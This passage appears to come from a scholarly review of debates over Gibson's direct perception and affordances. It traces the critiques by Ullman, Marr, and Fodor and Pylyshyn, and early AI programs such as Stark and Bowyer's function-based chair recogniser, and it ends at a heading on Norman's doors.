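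*Organization of affordance processing in perception-action systems* (2026) describes a model that assigns hand control, mechanical knowledge of tools and knowledge of function to three separate brain pathways. If the model is right, a camper uses one pathway to pick up a mallet by its handle, another to work out that it will drive in a tent peg, and a third to remember that it belongs with the croquet set. Osiurak and colleagues would reserve the word "affordance" for what the camper perceives when picking up the mallet.

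## Why did computational vision researchers reject direct perception?

Anyone who programs a machine to see must specify every step from the light to the result. Gibson described the light at length but said little about those steps, and he denied that they involved memory, inference or mental pictures. Between 1980 and 1982, Shimon Ullman, David Marr, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked him on this point. All but Pylyshyn worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Ullman and Marr were building computational theories of vision. Their arguments differ, and some count much more than others against the idea that people see what they can do with things.

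### Ullman's long sum

In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) proposed that a mental process is direct if nobody can break it down into simpler psychological steps that help explain its result. Explaining such a process further would mean moving from psychology to nerve cells.

He illustrated this with arithmetic. A person who has memorised that 7 + 5 = 12 retrieves the answer, like a machine that looks it up in a table. To add 347 and 285, however, most people add 7 and 5, write 2, carry 1, and go on to the next column until they reach 632. These steps explain, among other things, why someone who forgets to carry gets 522. A table could replace the procedure in principle, but it would need a million entries to cover every pair of numbers below 1,000. The procedure needs only the hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

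Ullman thought that vision, like a long sum, is worked out in meaningful steps. In an example from his own work on motion, dots are scattered over two transparent cylinders, one inside the other. A single snapshot looks like a random spray of dots, but when the cylinders turn, viewers immediately see the cylinders. Ullman had proved that if four points move rigidly and don't lie in one plane, three distant views are enough to determine their arrangement in depth, apart from a mirror reversal. A program that uses this result first has to match the dots in each view with those in the next, then find the rigid arrangement that fits. A lookup table would instead need an entry for every possible pattern of moving dots.

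Gibson could have welcomed half of this, since the proof shows that moving light contains the shape. Ullman agreed, and wrote that the role of processing is "not to create information but to extract it". The proof also assumes that things in the world are mostly rigid, much as Gibson relied on the normal surroundings of an animal.

Masking experiments also suggest that seeing has stages. If an experimenter flashes the letter G and follows it with a burst of random contours in the same place, the viewer can't report the letter. A shape that appears beside the letter, without overlapping it, can have the same effect, apparently at a later stage of processing. A second mask that hides the first can even make the letter visible again. These experiments count against the view that perception has no internal stages, although Gibson's followers could fairly answer that animals don't usually see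 the world in flashes.

William Mace, a psychologist and follower of Gibson, replied that Gibson didn't think this. Gibson used the word "direct" to distinguish seeing Niagara Falls from seeing a picture of it. A person at the falls can walk along the edge and look from elsewhere, and there is no picture between them and the water, whether on the retina, in the brain or in the mind. Gibson was willing to divide this activity into parts, such as turning the head, moving the eyes and focusing the lens, but he didn't divide it into computations.

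Mace was right about what Gibson meant, but this leaves Ullman's question unanswered, because something must happen between the light arriving and a person seeing a cylinder. Mace more or less granted this, writing that Gibson never arrived at the kind of theory of processes Ullman wanted. He added that Ullman had no theory of how animals explore their surroundings.

Ullman's test is also silent on whether a machine must know what an object is before it can tell what the object affords. Suppose a program measures the slant, height and extent of a surface and reports that a person could sit there, without ever classifying the thing as a chair or a ledge. Its procedure has several steps, so Ullman would call it indirect. But it has skipped the category, which the mediated approach treats as necessary. (Computer-vision researchers took up Ullman's definition in an experiment in 2015.)

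### Marr's praise and his complaint

Marr's criticism is better known than Ullman's, and more sympathetic. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that a complete explanation of seeing has three levels. The highest, which he called the computational theory, covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second describes the representation and the procedure, and the third describes the hardware. In his example of a cash register, the theory of addition explains why the machine adds prices rather than multiplying them. The procedure of carrying digits belongs to the second level, and the wheels or circuits belong to the third.

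Marr thought that Gibson had come closer than anyone in the study of perception to working at the highest level of analysis. Gibson had asked how people get constant perceptions of the world from constantly changing sensations, and Marr considered this the right question. It turned attention from the sensations to the properties of the world that a perceiver needs to recover.

Marr complained that Gibson hadn't noticed that detecting an invariant is itself a problem of information processing, and had greatly underestimated how hard it is. Gibson often wrote that a perceptual system "resonates" to an invariant, as if it only needed tuning. People who tried to write programs to detect invariants found that it took more than that. For example, the texture of a lawn grows denser towards the horizon, but a camera delivers only a grid of brightness values. Before a program can measure the density,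 it has to identify which patches are blades of grass, which are gaps and which are shadows.

Seeing depth with two eyes is another example. Suppose each eye receives an image of 100 identical dots. Any dot in the left image could match any dot in the right, so there are 10,000 possible pairs, and at most 100 are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio solved the problem using two facts about the world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have only one partner. And matter usually forms smooth surfaces, so depth should change gradually almost everywhere. Marr insisted that nobody could understand this ability by thinking about neurons alone, without also knowing why uniqueness and continuity are enough to select the right matches.

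I find it hard to see a good reply to this on Gibson's behalf.

 

Even a follower who rejects talk of computation has to explain how the eye and brain single out 100 matches from 10,000.

Marr was less persuasive about what things are for. He drew on the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's work with brain-damaged patients. Some patients with damage to the left side of the brain could tell that two photographs showed the same object from different angles, but couldn't name the object or say what it was for. Marr concluded that vision can deliver an object's shape without understanding its use, and he made recovering shape the main task of vision. This became the standard form of the mediated approach. Although the patients show that a person can see an object's shape without knowing its use, they don't show that people must recover the complete shape before they can see the use.

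Marr himself allowed for simpler vision in flies. A fly prepares to land when the pattern of light ahead of it expands fast enough, and Marr doubted that it had any representation of a surface as such. This is quite close to Gibson's account of how a pilot lands a plane.

### Shoes and Leonardos

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, argued that Gibson's theory had too little content to be false. Gibson held that people perceive things by picking up invariant properties. When someone sees that an object is a shoe, a Gibsonian can say that the person picked up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes share. Likewise, the art historian Bernard Berenson could recognize a genuine Leonardo da Vinci by looking at it, so presumably he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. A Gibsonian could give this kind of explanation for anything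 people can perceive, but it wouldn't explain how they perceive it.

Gibson therefore needed to limit the properties that people can pick up. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered several limits he might set. One was that people pick up only "ecological" properties, those that matter at the scale of an animal's life. But he seemed to identify these as the properties that animals can perceive, which is circular. Another was that people pick up whatever their perceptual systems respond to. But he held that practice makes those systems sensitive to ever subtler things, so this limit would not exclude properties such as being a shoe or being a painting by Leonardo.

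A more promising limit was to count only properties that figure in scientific laws as directly perceivable. Gold may be a grandmother's favourite metal, but the laws about gold are not laws about favourite metals, since they would still hold if she came to prefer silver. Laws connect the slant and texture of a surface with the light it reflects, but they don't seem to connect light with being edible or being a writing implement. Bread, oysters and liquorice share no pattern of reflected light that sets them apart from everything inedible. The limit therefore saves the theory from emptiness but excludes most affordances, which Gibson most wanted to count as directly perceived.

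Their next argument applies even to slant. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered cases in which the light reaching the eye doesn't match the scene. People see an object in a hologram because it produces the light that a real object would. If a lamp is turned off, they see nothing, although the objects in the room are still there. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the eye detects light, and that a person must somehow get from facts about the light to facts about the scene. Gibson said that the light contains information about the scene, but they took this to mean only that the two are correlated, which doesn't help an animal that can't exploit the correlation. A bird that flies into a window may receive the same light as a person who avoids it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the person infers the window from the light, using knowledge that the bird lacks.

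This second argument is weaker than the first. It shows that some process links the light to the perception, but that process could be automatic, built by evolution or practice, and involve nothing much like reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn used "inference" broadly enough to include automatic processes that a person's beliefs can't affect, while Gibson's followers meant something narrower when they rejected inference.

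### The snail, the shark and the vine

Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace replied in the same journal in the same year. They accepted that the theory needed a limit and said that natural law supplied it. In their view, an animal perceives a property only if a law connects that property with a pattern in the light, sound or other energy that reaches the animal. They also denied that a shoe was a fair example, because "shoe" names an object, not an affordance. A shoe affords various things, such as putting a foot in it or throwing it at somebody.

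Their main example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems just before the tide comes in. Let $c$ be the property of being climbable for this snail, $o$ the property of being an upright, opaque surface of a certain height and width relative to the snail, and $e$ a pattern in the light. They proposed two laws and drew a third from them:

$$e \rightarrow o, \qquad o \rightarrow c, \qquad \text{therefore} \quad e \rightarrow c$$

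The pattern specifies the surface, and a surface of that kind is climbable, so the pattern specifies something to climb. They called their description of $o$ an educated guess.

This does answer the point about edible things, because a law need only cover one species in its usual surroundings, not everything edible for every animal. Sharks, for example, find flatfish under the sand by the electric field the fish produce, and for a shark that field indicates food.

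Turvey and colleagues demanded an explanation from their critics in turn. If the snail infers that a stem is climbable, it must already have the idea of something climbable, or it couldn't frame the conclusion. It can't have got that idea from earlier inferences of the same kind, since those would have needed it too. They described relying on such unexplained ideas as taking out a loan on intelligence that science could never repay. Evolution might explain more than they allowed, by building the link between pattern and action into the snail. But that answer brings the two sides closer together, because a built-in link need not involve any ideas.

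The reply is weakest at the step from $o$ to $c$. When a researcher buried electrodes that imitated a flatfish's electric field, sharks dug for them. Seedlings of the tropical vine *Monstera gigantea* grow towards the darkest part of the horizon, which is normally a tree they can climb. If there is a dark box nearby, they grow into it and get too little light. Turvey and colleagues argued that neither the shark nor the vine makes an error, because a law links the pattern to the affordance in the organism's normal surroundings. They added that a law applies only where the properties it relates are present, just as the laws of electron orbits don't apply in the core of the sun.

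But the box changed only what was dark in the forest. If a box can break the connection between darkness and trees, the connection looks like a correlation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said. Denying error also gives up Gibson's advantage over von Uexküll, which was that Gibson could call the shark's attempt to eat an electrode a mistake. Favela and Anthony Chemero argued similarly in 2016 that illusions stop being a problem for direct perception once researchers consider perceiving and acting together. Active exploration does expose many illusions, but a shark that discovers an electrode by digging has already mistaken it for food.

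### A fish knife and a number plate

Turvey and colleagues were willing to treat Gibson's remark that a sharp edge affords cutting as a law. Light can specify a fish knife's blunt blade and broad tip, and perhaps that it would lift flesh from bone. But no law of optics or mechanics makes it the knife for the fish course. That depends on what its makers intended and on how people lay tables, and they could have chosen a different shape.

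A car's number plate is an even harder case. The light specifies a flat sheet with raised characters, so the first law holds. The second law would hold only if any such sheet showed that the car is registered. A good forgery doesn't show this, and neither does a genuine plate on a car whose registration has lapsed. The second law fails for the postbox in the same way.

Turvey and Carello (1985) accepted that such cases are different. They distinguished a car's relation to its licence, to its shadow, and to the optical flow it produces when moving. Only the last was at the core of Gibson's programme. They thought researchers should first understand the information animals use to get around in a cluttered place and study the other kinds later.

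That is a reasonable order of work, but it leaves what things are for outside direct perception. Turvey and colleagues held in 1981 that people infer or judge a property, rather than perceive it, if no law connects it with a pattern in the light. A design function depends on history and custom, much as being a painting by Leonardo does, so by this rule people judge it. The reply therefore defends direct perception of some possible uses but concedes design functions to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

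### Is an affordance a symbol in the head?

The argument resumed in 1993, this time over action. Several researchers had begun to argue that people act mostly by responding to their circumstances rather than by carrying out mental plans. They called this "situated action", and some cited Gibson. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, replied that none of this threatened the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols.

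Vera and Simon called a pattern inside a system a symbol if it stands for something and helps guide what the system does. They reasoned that an affordance can influence action only if the agent has registered it internally, so they took affordances to be internal symbols that encode, in simple form, what complicated arrangements of things outside the agent mean for action. They pointed to Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman had written to play a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracks things by their role, such as the bee that is chasing the penguin, instead of keeping a full map of the game. Supporters of situated action saw Pengi as an alternative to symbolic programs, but Vera and Simon considered its roles ordinary symbols, which a programmer had evidently been able to write.

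James Greeno, a psychologist who studied learning, answered Vera and Simon with Joyce Moore in 1993 and in an article on Gibson's affordances in 1994. Greeno and Moore objected that Vera and Simon used "symbol" too broadly, and wanted to keep the word for things that someone interprets as representing something else, such as a road sign or a sentence. In the 1994 article, Greeno argued that an affordance is whatever the setting contributes to an interaction, that an ability is whatever the agent contributes, and that neither makes sense without the other. For example, a gap affords passage to someone who can walk through it, and a person's ability to walk through a gap depends on its width.

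Suppose a robot measures a doorway, compares the width with its own, and sets a variable to "passable". For Vera and Simon, that variable is the affordance. If someone then bolts a wide tray to the robot without updating the program, the variable still reads "passable", but the robot jams in the doorway. The variable is now wrong about the fit between the robot and the doorway, so Greeno seems right that the affordance is the fit itself. Vera and Simon were right that a robot needs some internal state to act on an affordance, and a programmer can't tell from Greeno's definition how to produce that state.

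Both sides were more moderate than their opponents claimed. Simon had argued since the 1960s that an ant's winding path across a beach is due more to the shape of the beach than to any complexity in the ant, and he and Vera accepted that people often act without elaborate plans. Greeno and Moore accepted that people use symbols, and wanted to explain symbol use as another activity that takes place in a setting.

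### What Gibson's critics took from him

On the vision researchers' side, Fodor and Pylyshyn had also made concessions. They agreed with Gibson that earlier theorists had no good reason to start with a mosaic of points of light at a single instant. A speedometer responds to a rate of change without storing and comparing two positions, and a visual system could respond to motion in the same way. They credited Gibson with reviving interest in patterns spread over space and time. They also admitted that their own side had a version of his problem, because inference must start from premises that are not themselves inferred. Every theory must therefore say which properties the senses detect without inference.

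Gibson had said for decades that perceivers move in order to see, and computer scientists later conceded this point. In 1988 John Aloimonos, Isaac Weiss and Amit Bandyopadhyay showed that several problems about recovering shape have no unique or stable solution for a camera that stays still, but do have one for a camera that moves in a known way. Their system still calculated the shape, so they had adopted Gibson's idea of an active observer but not his rejection of computation.

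One pathway from the visual cortex runs towards the top of the brain and helps to guide movement, and another runs towards the temples and helps people to recognise things. In 2002 the psychologist Joel Norman suggested that Gibson had mostly described the first pathway and the followers of Helmholtz the second. This account fits steering and grasping well enough, but it fits tool use less well, because someone who picks up a screwdriver by the handle and turns a screw has to coordinate a grip with knowledge of what the tool does.

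In a less even-handed rereading in 2012, Warren argued that Marr had taken much of the idea of a computational theory from Gibson, including the need to understand the goal of vision and the information available before asking about mechanisms. Warren thought Marr then chose the wrong goal by assuming that vision should recover an exact three-dimensional description of the world that would serve for any task. A single image can't supply that, so Marr had to add assumptions, which Warren thought were often untrue of natural scenes.

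People don't seem to recover such a description either. Warren pointed to evidence that they misjudge exact depths and proportions but reliably see where a surface bulges, dips or forms a ridge. He argued that the light specifies these features without help from prior knowledge. A walker looking for a foothold may need little more. The argument is harder to extend to someone reaching for a cup, who has to open their fingers by about the right amount before touching it.

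## Did the first AI programs that reasoned about function come from Gibson?

The programmers' citations give little sign that these programs came from Gibson. Between 1971 and 1991 a few researchers, many of them at MIT, worked on programs that dealt with what objects are for. They credited one another and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence. Even so, one program's test for a seat closely matched the description Gibson had given.

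### Arches made of air

The oldest work in this line is a model of functional reasoning in design, published by Peter Freeman and Allen Newell in 1971. Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects*, later called it pioneering. Freeman and Newell described each component by the functions it provides and the functions it requires. A torch bulb provides light and requires current, while a battery provides current and requires something to hold it against the contacts. A designer connects components until every required function is provided. The appearance of the components plays no role in the model.

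Function entered machine vision through a criticism of a program that Patrick Winston wrote at MIT in 1970, which learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of block structures. Freiling (1973), in *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, objected that the program represented objects only by their structure. A table and a shelf can both hold a television, but they have little structure in common, so Winston's program had no way to group them.

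Freiling's main example was a drawing of stacked blocks in which Winston's method would find 15 arches, because almost any combination of blocks could count as a support. Freiling suggested defining an arch roughly as "something one can walk through". A program could represent the way through as a block of air with solid blocks on three sides. The drawing contains one such block of air, so it has only one arch.

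Whether something is a way through also depends on what is travelling. Freiling considered a bird, which can move in any direction, a ball, which can't roll upwards, and a creature with legs, which can climb only if the rise is small enough. He set the limit at a quarter of the creature's height. For a person 1.7 metres tall that is about 42 centimetres, which falls between the easiest and the highest steps in Warren's stair study eleven years later. Freiling hadn't measured anybody, and described such limits as ad hoc and perhaps slightly arbitrary. Gibson measured the surroundings against the animal. Freiling also proposed the reverse, working out the creature's size from the building, since it had to fit through the doors.

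All this was a proposal for a program that would receive a complete description of the blocks, with nothing hidden from view. Freiling also didn't want to define classes by function alone, because a table and a pedestal can each serve as the other. Gibson would not have seen this as a problem, since he denied that objects fall into fixed classes.

Dunlavey (1975), in *Control, Multiple Description, and Purpose in the Visual Perception of Complex Scenes*, described a working program that recognised furniture made of blocks, starting from the corners in a hand-coded line drawing. The program treated each assembly of blocks as a single solid from the outside and as a set of parts from the inside, so at the outer level a table with a single slab for a top would match one with a row of bricks. The program still recognised objects by shape, although it also kept a record of the forces on each block.

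Dunlavey sketched a scenario in which a learning program takes purpose into account. The program is shown two arches side by side and predicts that moving one will leave the other in place. Instead, one arch drags the other along. The program already represents glue and string as ways to make one object pull another, and it identifies this new method as depending only on shape. It works out which blocks caused the pulling, discards the other details, and stores what remains as a new concept, the hook. Here the object's use determines which features of its shape are worth describing.

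### A cup without a picture

Winston took up function himself ten years after Freiling's paper, in *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents* (Winston, Katz and colleagues, 1983). Their starting point was that cups vary too much in shape for anyone to tell a vision system what they all look like, but it is easy to say what a cup is for. They therefore gave their program a functional definition of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel, and had it work out a physical description.

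The program did this by borrowing explanations from other objects. A brick is stable because its bottom is flat, and a bowl holds liquid because it has a hollow that points upwards. *PROLOG EBG*, a short teaching version of the cup example, sets out the reasoning as rules:

$$\text{liftable} \wedge \text{stable} \wedge \text{open vessel} \rightarrow \text{cup}$$

$$\text{light} \wedge \text{has a handle} \rightarrow \text{liftable}$$

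$$\text{small} \rightarrow \text{light}$$

Similar rules connect a flat bottom with being stable, and an upward-pointing hollow with being an open vessel. The program then receives one example, a small object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. It proves from the rules that the object is a cup, then combines the physical facts used in the proof into a new rule that classifies any small object with those three features as a cup. If the example had also been red, the new rule would not include colour, because no step of the proof used it.

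The program needs only one example because it already has the explanations, and the rule it learns is only as good as they are. In the teaching version, a paper cup without a handle doesn't count as a cup because the rules don't classify it as liftable. A small saucepan counts because it meets every condition. A large feather tub with a handle and a flat bottom would also count, because the rules treat anything made of feathers as light.

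The cup program covers only the second of the two laws that Turvey and colleagues had proposed for the snail two years earlier, the one that leads from a kind of surface to its use. Winston and his co-authors acknowledged this limit in a passage that Connell and Brady quote: "At the moment, the physical description is given in English, bypassing vision."

### When the hammer is missing

Jonathan Connell and Michael Brady, also at MIT, set out to supply the missing step. Their program took ordinary grey-scale photographs of tools, model aeroplanes and model animals. It traced the outline of each object, found the lines about which parts of it were roughly symmetrical, and used these "spines" to divide the shape into pieces. It then described each piece in words such as "straight", "elongated" and "blunt", and recorded how the pieces joined. The program produced 51 such statements for a tack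 hammer and 239 for a model Boeing 747.

At first, Connell and Brady's program learned what things look like. Given three hammers, it kept what they had in common as its model of a hammer. Connell and Brady thought this would not be enough for the Mechanic's Mate, a larger project they had in mind to help a handyman with assembly and construction. They wrote that such a system would have to discover that wrenches and pliers belong together because of their function, despite their different geometry.

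They therefore defined a hammer for the program as something with a graspable part and a striking surface, and gave it examples of each. A graspable part had to have a straight, elongated spine and sides that curved only slightly. A striking surface had to be blunt and parallel to the spine of the graspable part. The program could then look for a substitute if someone needed to drive in a tack but had no hammer. It matched a screwdriver to this description, with the blade as the graspable part and the side of the plastic handle as the striking surface.

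This is a possible use, unrelated to the screwdriver's design function. The same answer follows from Gibson's list of tools, because any elongated object that someone can wield may serve as a hammer. *Device Representation for Modeling Improvisation in Mechanical Use Situations* (Hodges, 1989) later took up the problem of improvising with devices.

Connell and Brady's definition of "graspable" is much less like Gibson's. Gibson compared the object with the span of a hand, but their definition describes the part's proportions and not its size, so a telegraph pole would fit it as well as a screwdriver blade does. The program also had no information about weight or material, which they left for later, so it would have accepted a screwdriver made of foam rubber. Nor did it have a description of the tack or the board. Osiurak and colleagues argue that people have to reason about the things a tool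 acts on, but here the programmers had already done that reasoning when they decided that a hammer needs a blunt surface.

### A program that tested for somewhere to sit

Minsky had used the chair as an example in his 1985 book *The Society of Mind*, where he argued that knowledge about function must be combined with knowledge about structure. Defining a chair by its parts, such as a seat, four legs and a back, excludes beanbags and swivel chairs, while defining it by its use, as "something to sit on", includes the floor. Minsky wanted definitions that connect two such descriptions, which he called bridge definitions.

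Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, at the University of South Florida, turned the suggestion into a program and published it in 1991. They considered it the first working system to recognise three-dimensional objects from a purely functional definition, with no stored model of what any chair looks like. This approach is called function-based recognition. Later versions of the program were called GRUFF, which is also the usual name for the whole project.

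The program received a complete three-dimensional model of an object, made in a computer-aided design tool. The model listed the object's corners and the flat faces between them, in real units of length, and the object could be at any angle. The program divided the object into surfaces and solid pieces. It treated faces in nearly the same plane as a single surface, so that the slats of a chair back could function together as a back. It then used five tests to look for pieces that could perform the functions of a chair.

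The orientation test measured the angle between two surfaces, or between a surface and the ground. The dimensions test checked width, depth, area and height. The proximity test checked that one part was in the right place relative to another, for example that a back rest was close to the seat, above it and roughly centred on it. The clearance test checked that nothing blocked the space a person's trunk and legs would need.

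The stability test involved some physics. The program found the points where the object would touch the ground and drew the smallest convex outline around them. The object stands if its centre of mass lies above the area inside that outline. Someone sitting down moves the centre of mass, so the program also placed a weight at various points on the seat and tested again. Along one horizontal direction, if the object has mass $m$ and its centre is at $x_o$, and a sitter of mass $M$ is at $x_p$, the new centre is

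$$x = \frac{m x_o + M x_p}{m + M}$$

A 70-kilogram person sits on a five-kilogram stool whose base extends 15 centimetres either side of its centre. If they sit 10 centimetres off centre, the combined centre of mass is 9.3 centimetres out and the stool stays up. If they sit 20 centimetres off centre, the combined centre of mass is 18.7 centimetres out and the stool tips over.

Stark and Bowyer illustrated the order of the tests with an armchair. The program first looked for surfaces of about the right width and depth to sit on, and found three: the seat, the underside of the seat, and the back. It then calculated how to turn the chair to make each one horizontal. It rejected the back because nothing held it up at sitting height in that position. The seat and the underside both passed the clearance tests, but the underside failed the stability test because the program could find no stable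 way to stand the chair with that surface on top.

After identifying the seat, the program looked for a surface at right angles to it that could support a sitter's back. It found one, so it classified the object as a straight-back chair. Next it looked for armrests, meaning two surfaces parallel to the seat, one close to each side, with clear space above them, and found a pair. It then tested the armchair as a lounge chair, a high chair and a Balans chair (a kneeling chair with a pad for the sitter's knees), and the armchair scored zero on all three.

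Each test returned a score between zero and one for every surface that might do the job. For each measurement, the program stored a minimum, a maximum and an average, which Stark and Bowyer took from ergonomic research on human bodies. It scored a candidate seat on its area and height. If no part of the object could do a required job, the score for that kind of chair could fall to zero, and the program would move on to the next kind. Otherwise it combined the scores into a total that measured how well the object fit the description. An object could qualify as more than one kind of chair.

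Stark and Bowyer tested the program on 101 objects. Several people had modelled the objects, and each labelled their own as chairs or non-chairs by intuition.

| Designer's label | Objects | Program accepted as chairs | Program rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Not a chair | 63 | 17 | 46 |

The program missed one chair because it couldn't find an unbroken surface of the right width and depth. Missing only one is impressive for a system that had never stored an example of a chair, although it worked from perfect models, far better than a camera would have provided. The 17 non-chairs it accepted are more interesting, because they make up about a quarter of the non-chairs and almost a third of everything it called a chair.

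### Seventeen things that are not chairs

One of the 17 was a trash can. Turned upside down, it has a flat surface at about the right height for sitting, and it doesn't tip over under a sitter's weight. Others also had a surface that could support the back, so the program classed them as straight-back chairs. Stark and Bowyer called these results counter-intuitive but pointed out that all the objects *could* function as chairs.

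The program made 17 mistakes if its job was to name objects as people do, but it may have made none if its job was to find things to sit on. Gibson's theory predicts that objects people can sit on won't all share a name, as with the rock ledge and the couch, so a program that tested for sitting and accepted only chairs would have been poor evidence for him. The designers' labels are closer to what objects were designed for, while the tests check what they could be used for, so the two should disagree fairly often.

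The results still don't show that people could sit on those 17 objects. The program had no information about their materials, and a thin plastic trash can might collapse. Nobody sat on the objects, most of which existed only as computer models. Stark and Bowyer's published comparison used the designers' labels rather than people's answers to the question "Could you sit on this?"

Someone has to empty the trash can and turn it over before sitting on it. In its usual position it perhaps affords turning over, but not sitting. The program accepted an object if *any* position would work and never checked whether a person could get it into that position. It therefore identified what an object could become after some handling, which is useful but goes beyond anything Gibson wrote about the seat.

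The program was also stricter than Gibson in one respect. It rejected surfaces so large that they might belong to a couch or a table, although people sit on both, because it was meant to recognize only chairs. Another option made the program more lenient by rescaling an object to the size of a typical chair before testing it, so a doll's-house chair could pass even though nobody could sit on it.

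Apart from these differences, the program's tests look remarkably like the conditions in Gibson's 1979 chapter.

| Gibson's condition for a seat | What the program tested |
|---|---|
| Nearly horizontal | Angle to the ground, after turning the object if necessary |
| Nearly flat | Flat faces, grouped if nearly in the same plane |
| Extended enough for the sitter | Width, depth and unbroken area |
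| About knee-high | Height above the ground |
| Rigid enough for the sitter's weight | Nothing |
| No separate condition | Whether the object tips over |
| No separate condition | Room for the trunk and legs |

Stark and Bowyer did much of the mathematical work on seats that Gibson had left undone, and added two conditions he had missed. But they described a solid object in a computer, whereas Gibson needed a description of the light that reaches a viewer's eye. Their program also took its sizes from tables for an ordinary adult, so it gave the same answer for everybody, while a body-scaled ratio would have given different answers for an adult and a toddler.

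The program also works in an order that Gibson rejected. It starts from a finished three-dimensional shape, as the mediated approach requires, and assumes that the object is a chair before testing anything. It then eliminates surfaces one test at a time, while Gibson thought an animal would respond to the whole combination of properties at once. In *Seeing is Believing*, Brand, Birnbaum and Cooper (1992) defended a general position similar to the programmers', arguing that knowledge of function constrains and informs perception. Gibson thought that seeing a place to sit did not involve knowledge about chairs.

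Still, Stark and Bowyer's program put the category last in one important sense. It found a surface to sit on and concluded from that and its other tests that the object was a chair, whereas a conventional recogniser identifies a chair first and then looks up what chairs are for. Without the final label and the size limit that prevents mislabelling, the program would report places to sit.

A different criticism, from the programmers' own side, was that Stark and Bowyer wrote one recipe for an ordinary chair and a separate one for the Balans chair. Seng-Beng Ho's 1987 doctoral thesis had tried to cover both with a single functional definition, though only for flat cross-sections of objects that were already upright. A person who understands why a knee pad can partly replace a back rest doesn't need a second recipe, and could also make sense of a third kind of chair that nobody had programmed.

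### Who the programmers were reading

None of the 14 references in Stark and Bowyer's 1991 paper is to Gibson. They wrote that part of their inspiration came from Minsky's book and from articles he had posted to network newsgroups. They also discussed Winston's cup, Brady's work on tools and Ho's thesis. The only work of psychology on the list, by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, is about categories. Stark and Bowyer used it to explain why they had started with "chair" rather than something broader, such as "furniture", or narrower, such as "armchair".

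The earlier MIT papers don't cite Gibson either. Freiling listed six references, Dunlavey sixteen, and Connell and Brady several dozen. Dunlavey did cite the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder for the finding that children who confuse a triangle with a trapezoid have no trouble recognising scissors or a spoon. Connell and Brady cited two psychology textbooks on learning.

Four reference lists, three of them from a single laboratory, are a small sample of twenty years' work, and people don't cite everything that has influenced them. The MIT researchers of the 1980s had probably heard of Gibson, since Marr and Ullman were at the same institution and had both published criticisms of him, and Connell and Brady built on Marr's ideas about how to represent shape. But they probably didn't need Gibson's ideas to arrive at function. Winston's arch program had shown that a machine could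 learn structures but not recognise that two different structures did the same job, and reasoning about function was a natural way to fix that.

The dates also suggest that these programs did not come from Gibson. Freeman and Newell's model and Freiling's paper both came out before Gibson's 1979 chapter, although after he had first used the word "affordance" in 1966. Later writers who call this kind of work Gibsonian are describing a resemblance, at least for these four papers. The resemblance is easy to explain without any influence, because anyone who lists the physical conditions for sitting will soon include height, area and slope.

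### Picking the thing up

All these programs worked from a description or an image and never touched anything. Luca Bogoni and Ruzena Bajcsy, who worked at a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, thought this was a mistake. In *An Active Approach to Functionality Characterization and Recognition* (1992), they argued that a machine that looks at an object can only form a hypothesis about its function, and has to use the object to find out whether the hypothesis is true.

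They gave the example of putting something down on a surface that may not hold it. People lower the object gently, let go a little at a time and watch what the surface does, rather than calculating the weight and the stress. A robot that tested a trash can this way would find out whether the plastic was strong enough, which is the one condition in Gibson's list that Stark and Bowyer's program didn't test.

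Bogoni and Bajcsy distinguished three kinds of function. *Inherent* functions follow from an object's physical properties, such as holding water in a deep hollow. *Intended* functions are the ones its designer gave it, such as driving screws. *Imposed* functions are uses its designer did not intend, such as hammering with a bowl or cutting with a fork. In the terms used here, intended functions are design functions, and the other two are possible uses.

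The division is helpful, but they weren't entirely consistent about how a machine could discover each kind. They wrote that nobody can deduce an intended function directly from an object's physical structure, giving the hammer and screwdriver as examples. A few pages later they said that simple perceptual tests can recover both inherent and intended functions, and that only imposed functions require a machine to carry out the task. These statements are consistent only if the machine already knows what such objects are meant for. Handling a screwdriver shows that it can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, and handling alone doesn't show which use its maker intended.

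Bogoni and Bajcsy's most Gibsonian idea is that a function is relative to whoever is acting. A small coin is easy to pick up, but not for someone wearing boxing gloves, and one robot gripper may be able to lift a large bar that another can't. They saw that a machine learning from its own attempts can show that the bar is liftable by lifting it, but can't show that it isn't by failing, because a different grip or hand might succeed and the machine could never try them all. They proposed that the machine treat a failure as no evidence either way.

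That is sensible if the goal is to learn what the bar affords in general. For a robot with only one gripper, it discards useful information, because a bar that this gripper repeatedly fails to lift is very probably not liftable for that robot. Under Gibson's definition, the important question is what the bar affords that particular robot.

Most of the 1992 report is a formal scheme for describing such tests rather than an account of a robot carrying them out. It represents a task as a set of states with events that lead from one to the next. In piercing, for example, a tool approaches the material, touches it, presses on it and breaks through. The robot follows the task through its sensors, but the scheme doesn't require it to predict or detect every event. Simple tasks combine into longer ones. The description always includes the tool, the hand or gripper that holds it, and the target it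 acts on, whereas Connell and Brady's description of a hammer didn't include a target.

Stark and Bowyer's project later moved in the same direction. Bowyer's *Object Recognition Based on Functionality* lists seven further papers from 1993 to 1998, which extend the method to dishes and objects with moving parts, and from complete models to partial ones. In the last of these papers, Melanie Sutton, Stark and Bowyer described GRUFF-I. The "I" stands for "interaction": the program reasons about the shape of a piece of furniture or a dish, then plans how to physically interact with it.

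## How did the word "affordance" enter computing?

The word "affordance" entered computing through *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, a book about doors, taps and light switches by the American cognitive psychologist Donald Norman. It was published in 1988, three years before Stark and Bowyer's chair program appeared. Interface designers took the word from Norman, who had already changed its meaning. A group of AI researchers then extended it from interfaces to hand tools, and vision researchers later applied it to work on function that had previously been done without the term.

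### Norman's doors

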